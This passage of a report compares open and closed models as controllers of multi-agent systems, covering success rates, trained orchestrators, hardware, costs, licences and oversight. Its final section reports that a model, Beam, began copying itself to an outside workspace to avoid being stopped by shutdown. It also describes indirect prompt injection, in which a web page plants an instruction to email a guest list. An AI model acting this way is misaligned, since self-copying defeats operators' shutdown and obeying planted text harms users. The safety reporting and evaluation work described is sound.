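An open controller that succeeds 20% of the time could outperform a closed one that succeeds 60% of the time if it gets five attempts at each task. If it stops at its first success, it would average only about 4.5 attempts, even with a limit of ten. The open controller could then save money if each of its attempts cost less than about a fifth as much as one by the closed controller.

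Real attempts are rarely independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks each time. For example, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeded in half its attempts at that last third, its average success rate would be 50%, and the formula would predict that it solves 97% of all the tasks within five attempts. It would actually solve 66%, and more attempts could never raise that above 67%.

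Bechard and colleagues found similar clustering across different versions of the same kind of task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.7% of tasks on one platform with a terminal. If its successes were independent, it would have completed all ten versions for about 9% of the kinds of task. It did so for 40.6%, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. Running the same agent again probably won't help with tasks like these, but using different models or different instructions for each attempt may.

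Someone or something also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts some wrong ones, and the agent stops at the first result that it accepts. With a 20% chance of success per attempt and up to ten attempts, the chance of ending with a correct result is:

| Wrong results that the checker accepts | Chance of a correct final result |
|---|---|
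| None | 89% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 45% |

More attempts would hardly help in the last two cases. With a checker that accepts 10% of wrong results, the chance of success never exceeds 71%, because the agent too often stops at a wrong answer.

*OrchSLM* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) measured how hard it is to choose the right answer without a reliable checker. The study collected answers from seven small open models and tried many ways of picking one, such as counting votes or trusting the model with the best record.

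| Questions | At least one answer was right | Best method picked a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 97.6% | 91.7% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| Many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 84.2% | 64.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 78.5% | 43.3% |

Much of the science gap is likely due to luck rather than wasted knowledge. GPQA questions have four options, so seven random guesses would include the right one 87% of the time. A team of agents can also produce a correct result by luck, but a developer cannot use it without a checker.

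Accuracy typically peaked with three or four models, after which extra models added more wrong answers that agreed with each other. Giving more weight to the stronger models helped on all four tests.

Repeated attempts therefore suit software tasks with good automated tests better than open-ended research. They also suit tasks that the harness can undo. An agent can safely search for a restaurant five times, but if it tries to book five times, the group may end up with five reservations. In one run by Bechard and colleagues, an agent created two records when the task asked for one, and the checker still counted the run as a success because it only tested whether a matching record existed.

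### Training a small controller

Training takes more work, but it can change a controller's behavior rather than just work around its mistakes. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to direct tools and other models, including GPT-5. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high scores on training tasks.

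1. **Create the tasks.** A language model invents a database, a set of tools and some requests, along with the correct actions for each request. The team discards any task that causes errors, that models cannot solve in eight tries, or that needs no action at all.
2. **Vary the conditions.** Each task comes with a random selection of tools and different prices. Some also include a user's preference, such as searching local files instead of the internet for privacy.
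3. **Let the controller try.** It makes several attempts at each task, with up to 50 turns per attempt. On each turn, it reasons, calls a tool or model, and reads the result.
4. **Score each attempt.** A failed attempt gets zero. A successful one gets a weighted sum of its scores for correctness, cost, speed and use of the preferred tools. The user's preferences set the weights.
5. **Compare the attempts.** Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

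The comparison in step 5 uses

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

where R is an attempt's score and A is how strongly training should reinforce it. For example, suppose two attempts fail, an expensive one succeeds with a score of 0.6, and a cheap one succeeds with a score of 1. The values of A are −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. Training reinforces both successes, but the cheap one three times as strongly. Because every failure scores zero, the controller can't earn anything by giving up cheaply.

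The team tested the result on very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam), fact-finding questions (FRAMES) and simulated customer service (τ²-Bench). "Basic tools" here include web search and running code. The cost is an average over the first two tests.

| Controller | Can call other models? | Academic questions | Fact-finding | Customer service | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
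| Qwen3-8B, untrained | No, basic tools only | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6¢ |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | No, basic tools only | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2¢ |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8¢ |

The trained 8-billion-parameter controller beat GPT-5 on all three tests at less than a third of the cost. However, about 80% of its improvement on the academic questions came from giving it access to other models, before any training. The untrained version relied heavily on GPT-5. Training added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds, mainly by teaching the controller when a cheaper model would be good enough.

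GPT-5 did worse when it could call other models because it gave most of the work to the weaker GPT-5-mini. GPT-5's customer-service score is also lower than the 84.2 that OpenAI reported, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce. The trained controller would have lost to GPT-5 if the comparison had used OpenAI's figure.

This system depends on a closed model. The controller called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps on the customer-service tasks, and GPT-5 also helped grade answers during training. Anyone can download the controller, but its published scores are for the full system, including GPT-5.

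### Controllers that use only open models

In *MAESTRO*, Wu, Zhai and colleagues (2026) removed that dependence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter controller to answer questions about images with the help of five open models, none larger than 9 billion parameters. These include one that specialises in charts and another in medical images. On each turn, the controller picks a model, a procedure for it to follow and a question to ask. It earns 1 point for a correct final answer and loses 1 point for breaking the required format.

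Training raised MAESTRO's average over ten tests from 52.7% to 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for GPT-5 and 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six of the ten tests closely resembled its training data. On the other four, MAESTRO averaged 71.4% and GPT-5 70.9%, effectively a tie. GPT-5 was still far ahead on difficult visual mathematics, with 61.5% to MAESTRO's 43.4%.

Those are good results for a set of small models, but the task is narrow. MAESTRO has at most four turns and mostly has to send each question to the right specialist, which takes much less planning than a day-long software project. Wu and colleagues also report 72.9% on customer-service tasks, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison leaves out the untrained controller, so it doesn't show how much of the score comes from training.

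In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter controller, ParaManager, to split up problems and run up to four calls at once. Its subagents were three open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. They first trained ParaManager to imitate 4,470 successful runs by Qwen3-30B, favouring runs that had recovered from a failed tool call. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems. The reward depended on correct answers, valid format, cost, and using several tools in parallel.

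ParaManager averaged 70.5% over eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and coding. It scored 63.4% after the imitation stage alone. Running the full version's calls one at a time lowered its score to 66.5%.

GPT-OSS-20B, one of the subagents, came close to ParaManager with a much simpler method. It scored 66.9% by answering each question eight times and taking the most common answer. Most of ParaManager's lead over that method came from mathematics and coding. But on coding, ParaManager did no better than Qwen3-30B alone, so the controller added little there.

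### Training for parallel subagents in Kimi K2.5

Moonshot AI used a related method on a much larger open model, Kimi K2.5. During training, the controller could create subagents, but the subagents did not learn. This made it easier to tell what to reinforce, because if the subagents had also been changing, a failure could have come from a bad plan or from a subagent that had just become worse.

Moonshot rewarded the controller mainly for the final result, with smaller rewards for starting subagents in parallel and for subtasks that the subagents finished. The first of these smaller rewards countered a tendency to do everything in sequence, and the second discouraged the controller from creating subagents that achieved nothing. Moonshot gradually reduced both to zero during training so that the controller would learn to use subagents only where they improved the result. The company reported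 that this cut the time for some tasks by a factor of up to 4.5.

In a different system, tested by Gao and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 still ran more subagents at once than any other controller. But it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Subagents that repeat each other's work or wait for each other add to the count without saving much time.

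The quality of the results did not carry over well either. Moonshot reported a score of 79.0 on WideSearch, the test of filling in tables from web searches, with Kimi K2.5 directing subagents in the company's own system. Gao and colleagues measured 12.1 on 50 questions from the same test. Their harness was different, and their subagents were cheap models instead of copies of Kimi, so the two scores are not cleanly comparable. But the difference is large enough to make a developer cautious about relying on a score from someone else's system.

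Moonshot's own system can run without closed models, as can those of MAESTRO and ParaManager:

| System | Size of controller | Models it directed | Did the main results need closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmExp | Various | Two open and four closed models | Yes, for the notes and some subagents |
| ToolOrchestra | 8 billion parameters | Open models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini | Yes |
| MAESTRO | 4 billion | Five small open models | No |
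| ParaManager | 4 billion | Three open models | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | Copies of Kimi | No |

### Replacing the subagents

New models come out every few weeks, so a trained controller is much more useful if it can direct models it wasn't trained with. Su and colleagues tested theirs with a new set of models that did not include GPT-5. The controller's score fell from 80.2 to 48.8 on the customer-service tasks and from 37.1 to 22.0 on the academic questions.

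Most of that drop probably reflects the new subagents, because every controller's customer-service score fell sharply. The trained controller still beat the untrained Qwen3-8B on all three tests, and by more than before. On fact-finding, its lead grew from 7 points to 39. Its ability to choose between models seems to have transferred, even though the whole system performed much worse.

In a harder test, Yuan and colleagues gave the published ToolOrchestra controller their own three open subagents. It averaged 66.2%, slightly below GPT-OSS-20B answering alone and voting. Because they were comparing it with their own system, they had less reason to maximize its score. Still, the result suggests that a controller trained to call GPT-5 selectively is of limited use when GPT-5 is unavailable.

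ParaManager's advantage shrank with new subagents. On mathematics, it led the best voting result by 4.3 points with the models it was trained on, but by only 1.6 points with three larger models, including the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash.

On four further tests, MAESTRO's average score rose from 52.7% to 59.5% after Wu and colleagues added two models and four procedures, without retraining the controller. But they had written the procedures for those tests, so a developer would need to know roughly what tasks to expect.

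Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, argue that trained controllers struggle with new subagents because they learn planning and model choice together. A controller might learn that a certain model is good at geometry, which is useless once that model is gone. In their system, DEORCH, the controller divides the task without knowing which models are available, and a second program assigns the models.

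To add a new model, the developer runs it once on a fixed set of sample tasks. The program then estimates how suitable it is for a subtask from its results on similar samples:

suitability = α₁o₁ + α₂o₂ + … + αₙoₙ

Each o is 1 if the model solved that sample and 0 if it didn't. Each α is the sample's weight, which is higher for samples that resemble the subtask, and the weights add up to 1. If three samples have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model solved the first and third, its suitability is 0.7. Wu and Lu report that DEORCH remains effective with an entirely new set of models and no retraining. The estimate depends on the samples, so for an unfamiliar kind of work it would still be a guess at first.

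### Learning from closed models' outputs

ParaManager's imitation stage is a form of distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. ParaManager's teacher was an open model. Distillation becomes contentious when the teacher is closed, because the leading developers of closed models forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers of open models, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the targets included tool use and coding by agents, both central to a controller's work. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

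DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on DeepSeek-R1. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models. That reply covers only R1 and came before Anthropic's report, so it doesn't settle the later accusations.

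Even if Anthropic's figures are right, they don't measure how much distillation contributed to the progress of open models, because the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a model learns. ParaManager learned the basics of its role from only 4,470 runs, while millions of ordinary chatbot answers might teach a controller very little. The effect also depends on the student model. The same notes from GPT-5.4 raised Qwen3.5-397B's average by 4.1 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 0.6, although reading notes is a much weaker form of learning than training.

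Imitation may also be only the first stage of training. ParaManager gained 7 points by practising on its own after imitation training, and ToolOrchestra's controller learned through practice without an imitation stage. To measure how much of open models' catch-up comes from closed models, a developer would have to compare versions of the same large model trained with and without closed models' outputs. No leading open developer is known to have published such a test, so confident claims that distillation explains most of the catch-up, or almost none of it, go beyond the public evidence.

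## Working out who can build and run an autonomous agent system

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few people own a computer that can run it. Most builders rent access instead, which brings back some of the dependence that open weights were supposed to remove. The amount of dependence varies by builder, so this section considers four cases in turn: an individual with one graphics card, a small firm that rents access, a large firm or state with its own servers, and a frontier developer.

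### How much memory a controller needs

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the graphics cards that run it. The weights take up

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits, a common setting for running large models, each parameter needs half a byte.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Example of hardware with enough memory |
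|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | A good laptop |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card (24 GB) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 161 GB | One B200 data-centre card (192 GB) |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 GB | A server with eight H100 cards (640 GB) |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | A server with eight H200 cards (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight B300 cards (2,304 GB) |

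Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the graphics-card rental company Hyperstack. That makes it much faster but doesn't save memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

The formula gives a lower bound. Kimi K3's actual files come to 1,561 GB, about 4.5 bits per parameter. A server with eight B200 cards has 1,536 GB of memory, which is enough for the estimate but 25 GB too little for the files, as another rental company, Spheron, points out.

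The cards also need memory for context. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page reported running Kimi K3 on 16 H200 cards. The weights took up 103 GB of each card's 141 GB, and the settings left space for 308,608 tokens of context, less than a third of the million the model can handle. All the agents running at once share that space. A controller and five subagents with 50,000 tokens each would nearly fill it.

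### An individual with one graphics card

A consumer card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so it can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with about 9 GB left over. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model for agents, is that size. Qwen3.6-27B, which did well in the controller tests, would also fit, as would the older Qwen3-30B, which did badly. Mozilla puts the best model that runs on a single graphics card 23 points below the top of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the best that runs on a single server 10 points below.

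Someone with more money could buy a high-end Mac Studio, whose processor and graphics chip share one large memory. LLM Stats reports that GLM-5 fits on one when compressed to 241 GB. This compression stores each parameter in 2 bits, which allows only four possible values and probably reduces the model's accuracy somewhat.

Spheron estimates that fully training a model takes about four times as much memory as running it, while LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, takes about 50% more. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 16 GB to run, so LoRA would just about fill a 24 GB card and full training would need 64 GB. A hobbyist could adapt a small controller, but would have to rent hardware to repeat most of the training methods in the previous section.

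Once the hardware is paid for, the running cost is mainly electricity. Nobody can withdraw access to the model, although the agent may still depend on outside services such as web search.

### A small firm that rents access

A small firm can use almost any public controller by paying per token. At the low end, GLM-5.3-Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to IntuitionLabs. The open Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, the same as the closed GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, at the high end, costs twice as much. Open models are therefore not always cheaper per token, and the total cost also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

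The developer of a closed model can ban a firm's account, withdraw the model or raise the price. With an open model, the firm can switch hosts. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that soon after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights in July, seven companies were offering the model on the marketplace OpenRouter, most at Moonshot's own price.

Before the weights came out, users could lose access to Kimi K3 as easily as to any closed model, because only Moonshot could offer it. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity within days of unveiling the model and stopped accepting new subscriptions.

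The firm could also rent graphics cards and run the model itself. In November, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300 cards, or about $472,000 a year. That was a "spot" price, which is lower because the owner can usually take the machines back at short notice. At Kimi K3's list price of $15 per million output tokens, $53.92 buys 3.6 million tokens, so the rented server would have to produce about 1,000 tokens every second to break even on output alone. Counting input charges lowers that threshold, perhaps by a lot, since agents take in many more tokens than they produce. A firm that runs a few agents during office hours will still almost certainly pay less by the token.

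### A large firm or state with its own servers

An organisation with a single eight-card server can run GLM-5.3, which needs about a quarter as much memory as Kimi K3. SemiAnalysis reports that Artificial Analysis scored the two models level in August. At Hyperstack's rate of $2 per H100 card per hour, the server would cost $16 an hour to rent.

Kimi K3 needs more hardware. The serving guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, specifies at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 cards, and several servers for real traffic. Nvidia's recipe uses 32 H200 or 16 GB200 cards to run one copy of the model. Hyperstack ran it with its full million-token context on 32 H100 cards for $64 an hour.

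A system with enough memory can still be too slow. On the 16 H200 cards, Kimi K3 wrote 16.8 tokens per second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to 147 tokens per second, or less than three per request. A controller that starts dozens of subagents on such a system would wait a long time for their reports. The user expected newer cards to be much faster, because the H200 can't process Kimi K3's number format directly.

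Self-hosting also takes engineering work. The vLLM guide warns that Kimi K3 occasionally writes tool requests in an unexpected format, and recommends checking each request and retrying. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common challenge with open models was computing or infrastructure costs, named by 27%. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

No supplier can switch off a model that runs on the organisation's own servers. But the organisation will want more accelerator cards as its use of the model grows, and manufacturers can refuse to sell them or a government can restrict their export.

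### A frontier developer

A frontier developer has its own models, including unreleased ones, so no other company can withdraw its controller. Developing a frontier model costs much more than running a finished one. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon released Ergo 11 months after assembling the team that built it. Amazon already had data centres and its own chips, yet Ergo still trails the best closed models. A developer can also be short of computing power after training, as Moonshot was when it built a near-frontier model but couldn't serve everyone who wanted it.

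### Cost per completed task

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the costs of a 100-million-token run in which an agent tries to break into a simulated company network. It also compares costs on shorter tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Models compared | Long run, closed | Long run, open | Per solved task, closed | Per solved task, open |
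|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 | $46 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 | $1.19 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 cost 60% less than its rival and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 98% less. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. DeepSeek has since raised its prices. According to Mozilla, its output price rose by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August. Even if every charge had risen by a factor of 4.6, the long run would still cost less than $6.

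The price given for the long run covers one attempt, and the cheapest attempts achieved less. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far into the simulated network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller closed model.

CAISI found a smaller cost difference when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar ability. On tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the saving in AISI's table therefore probably comes from avoiding an expensive flagship, which a builder can also do with a small closed model.

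The cost of an agent depends heavily on caching. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and hosts charge less for text that they have just processed. In CAISI's price list, DeepSeek V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input ($1.74 against $0.75 per million tokens) but a fifth as much for cached input ($0.0145 against $0.075). Suppose an agent reads 10 million tokens and writes 100,000:

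| Share of input that is cached | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $1.36 | $1.54 |
| None | $17.75 | $7.95 |

A harness that rewrites the start of the prompt at every step would lose most of the cache discount and make the open model the more expensive one.

These comparisons leave out failed tasks. If a builder can recognise failures and each new attempt has the same chance of success, then

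cost per completed task = (price per attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Amazon (2026) published success rates for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 on several tests in its announcement of Ergo. Kimi's tokens cost half as much as Claude's. The last column assumes that both models use the same number of tokens and that checking is free.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi's cost per completed task, as a share of Claude's |
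|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding tasks) | 77.9% | 71.3% | 46% |
| AI SWE (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 58.6% | 85.3% | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7% | 61.2% | 86% |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's private long tasks) | 13.1% | 60.1% | 229% |

On the longest tasks, the model with half the token price costs more than twice as much per result. People most want an autonomous controller for long tasks, so this row matters most to many builders. But Amazon designed the private tests, and no outsider can check them.

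*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. At those rates, a run with Kimi K3 would have to cost less than a sixth as much as a run with either closed model to be cheaper per success. One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, though, because it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

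The cost of checking can cancel an even larger price difference. AISI measured costs of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. If each attempt at some harder set of tasks cost the same amounts, the models succeeded on 40% and 90% of them, and a person spent $10 worth of time checking each attempt, a completed task would cost $25.70 with the open model and $25.00 with the closed one.

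### The Kimi K3 licence

Moonshot lets companies use Kimi K3 internally for free, but its licence restricts anyone who sells access to the model. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The licence's definition of that business excludes customer chatbots and features inside other products, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. Any commercial product built on Kimi K3 must display the model's name if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. These restrictions make Kimi K3 "Weights Available AI", the least open of the G7's four grades.

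The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it. It also says that a US host with a Moonshot contract is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, which sanctions or a Commerce Department order could forbid. Previously, a host could download a Chinese model without dealing with its developer, and the former US official Peter Harrell has argued that courts might treat this as a transfer of information that the government can't easily block. If the government forbade a host's contract with Moonshot, a small firm that rents Kimi K3 from that host could lose access.

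Zhipu AI has taken a similar step with GLM-5.3, though its threshold is $10 billion in revenue over 12 months, which few companies reach. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has the standard MIT licence, which allows almost any use. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that people had downloaded the Flash model 441,348 times by September 2, against 94,403 for GLM-5.3. Its lighter hardware requirements probably explain more of that difference than its licence does.

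### Reliance on Chinese developers, and new US models

Mozilla reported that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but in November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported that American companies already use Chinese open models widely. The committees said that much of this use is hard to trace, and noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

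The committees compare these models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent billions to replace. The comparison works for the difficulty of switching, since a company may need months to replace a model built into its products. It works less well for the risk of losing access, because a downloaded model keeps running without its developer. If Beijing ended foreign releases, builders would lose only future versions, though that is still a serious loss when new versions arrive every few months.

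US alternatives have improved quickly. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that until October, more than 20 Chinese open models were better than the best Western one. Meta then released Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, and the start-up Reflection announced Beam. Lambert estimates that these two models roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. Meta's licence is at least as restrictive as Moonshot's. Products must display "Built with Muse", companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence to deploy the model, and everyone must follow an acceptable-use policy.

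Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1, at $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Amazon's results leave it unclear whether the company has caught up. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's private tests, while Kimi won eight of the nine public ones. Private tests are harder to train for, but Amazon chose these and wrote them around its own work. On the private coding tasks, Ergo cost $1.41 per attempt and succeeded 65.4% of the time, which comes to $2.16 per completed task, compared with $2.70 for Kimi. A US company that wants to avoid Chinese models now seems to give up little by doing so, at least for coding.

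### Whether openness spreads the power to build

Supporters of open models argue that these models let people build things no vendor would sell them. Mozilla's examples include a Māori broadcaster that makes its own speech models and an app that diagnoses cassava disease offline on a farmer's phone. AISI, which worries about misuse, agrees that open models offer a base that providers can't change or withdraw. Small open models can also outperform leading models on narrow tasks. In *How to Train Your Little Dragon*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to speed up programs that run on graphics cards. It produced correct results more often than six leading models without special training for the task, including GPT-6 Astra, and its programs ran faster.

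Sceptics reply that open weights mostly shift dependence from models to computing power. Krywko describes Moonshot's release as a way to put other companies' computing power behind its model. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, so open models can concentrate business in a few large hosts. Amazon gives away Ergo but optimised it for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), wrote that it was unclear how easy the model would be to run elsewhere. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, notes that Amazon introduced the model alongside a chip-and-computing system for cheaper AI.

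The supporters are right about models of up to about 30 billion parameters, which an individual can own and which can now do some real work as controllers. The sceptics have the better argument about the largest models, although a builder who rents an open model such as Kimi K3 can still choose between several hosts. A closed model is available only from its developer and perhaps a few licensed hosts. Licences that require every large host to sign a contract with the developer weaken the open model's advantage.

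### Choosing a closed, open or mixed system

In Mozilla's survey, half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. A builder can decide as follows:

1. **Rule out what you can't accept.** If data may not leave the building, only a self-hosted model will do. If losing a provider for a month would ruin the business, a closed model can't be the only controller.
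2. **Collect 50 or more of your own tasks,** with a way to check each result. Include the longest ones, because that is where cheap models tend to lose their advantage.
3. **Test three controllers in the same harness:** a leading closed model, a large open one from a reliable host, and a small closed or open one.
4. **Calculate the cost per completed task,** including the time people spend checking. If two controllers come out within about 20% of each other, choose the one that is easier to replace.
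5. **Try a mixed system.** Start with the strongest controller you can afford and give routine parts to cheap subagents, since the building-energy tests found that the controller matters more. In the restaurant example, a closed model could plan while a small open one reads the menus. Microsoft's system for finding software flaws sends 90% of its tasks to a small model and the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4, which DeepLearning.AI says halved its costs.
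6. **Decide where to run any open model.** Rent by the token unless the data must stay in-house or your use is heavy and steady enough to keep a server busy. A self-hoster also has to supply the monitoring that a closed provider would include.
7. **Read the licence,** including the revenue limits for affiliates and any rules about the model's outputs. Ask the host whether it has the agreements it needs.
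8. **Keep a second controller ready.** Store a copy of the open weights if you can run them, and repeat the test on the backup whenever you change the harness. A backup that worked with last year's tools may fail on the day you need it.

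## Keeping oversight of agents with open and closed controllers

If a company moves its restaurant agent from a rented closed model to an open one on its own server, it keeps its spending limits and its logs but loses the provider's monitoring. How much that matters depends on where the danger comes from. The operator, meaning the person or company that runs the agent, could face or cause three kinds of trouble:

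- **Mistakes:** an honest operator has a weak controller that gets things wrong.
- **Hijacking:** an honest operator's agent follows instructions that someone has hidden in a web page, email or file.
- **Misuse:** a malicious operator uses the agent to do harm on purpose.

The safeguards that disappear with open weights are mostly meant to prevent misuse. An honest operator relies mainly on limits in the harness and its environment to protect against mistakes and hijacking, and these limits work with both open and closed models.

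### Who operates each safeguard

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open model from a host | Self-hosted open model | Can the operator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Developer | Developer, before release | Developer, before release | Yes, with the weights |
| Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs | Developer | Host, if it runs any | Operator, if it adds any | Only when self-hosting |
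| Usage monitoring | Developer | Host, if it does any | Operator | Only when self-hosting |
| Account bans | Developer | Host | Nobody | Self-hosting avoids them |
| Recall of a released model | Developer | Host, for its own service | Nobody | Self-hosting avoids it |
| Permissions | Operator | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment) | Operator | Operator | Operator | Yes |
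| Human approval | Operator | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Logs | Operator and developer | Operator and host | Operator | Only its own |

Classifiers, monitoring, bans and recall work only if someone controls access to the model. AISI points out that developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private systems. The published model keeps its trained refusals, but people with the weights can often remove them easily.

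A company that hosts an open model can screen requests and ban customers much as the developer of a closed model does, but a banned customer can often switch to another host.

A malicious operator can switch off its own sandbox and approvals with any model, but it can't switch off the developer's monitoring of a closed model. That monitoring does little for an honest operator whose agent makes ordinary mistakes, since a classifier for detecting weapons questions won't flag a restaurant booking made for the wrong day.

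### Mistakes, and how they spread

A weaker planner makes more mistakes, so the operator has to catch more of them. Suppose a closed controller proposes one harmful action in every 100 that need approval, an open one proposes three, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. For every 1,000 actions reviewed, one harmful action gets through with the closed controller and three with the open one. To match the closed controller's rate, the reviewer would have to catch about 97% of the open controller's harmful actions.

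The controller's own errors need the most attention because they can reach every subagent. Suppose a user has a nut allergy, and the controller omits it when briefing three subagents that read menus. The subagents follow their instructions, and none of their reports mentions nuts. Comparing the reports won't reveal the error because all three have the same omission. If one subagent misread a menu instead, only its own report would be wrong.

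If the controller and each of its three subagents have a 5% chance of such an error, the controller's errors spoil an average of 0.15 reports per task, the same as the subagents' errors combined. But the controller spoils all three reports at once in 5% of tasks, while three independent subagents would all fail together in only one task in 8,000.

Early errors are also hard to undo. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a harness shortens an agent's history to save space and the summary drops one of the user's limits. The agent gets no signal that anything is missing, and later steps build on the faulty summary. If the harness has discarded the original text, nobody can restore the limit.

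A controller that plans well still needs limits, because it may break a rule to finish its task. Reflection tested this for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) by giving Beam and other models ordinary tasks in which they could also weaken some control over themselves. Beam never resisted shutdown or weakened oversight of its actions. But in one scenario, it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy could do the rest. It usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed.

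Several of the other models never tried to copy themselves in that scenario, but only because they did not predict that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Their results are therefore a weak reason to trust the next version.

### Hijacking

Agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one combined input. A restaurant's web page could include an instruction to email the guest list to a stranger, and the agent might treat it as part of its task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the usual test, in which testers give the agent a legitimate task, plant an attacker's instruction in the data, and count the attack as successful if the agent carries it out.

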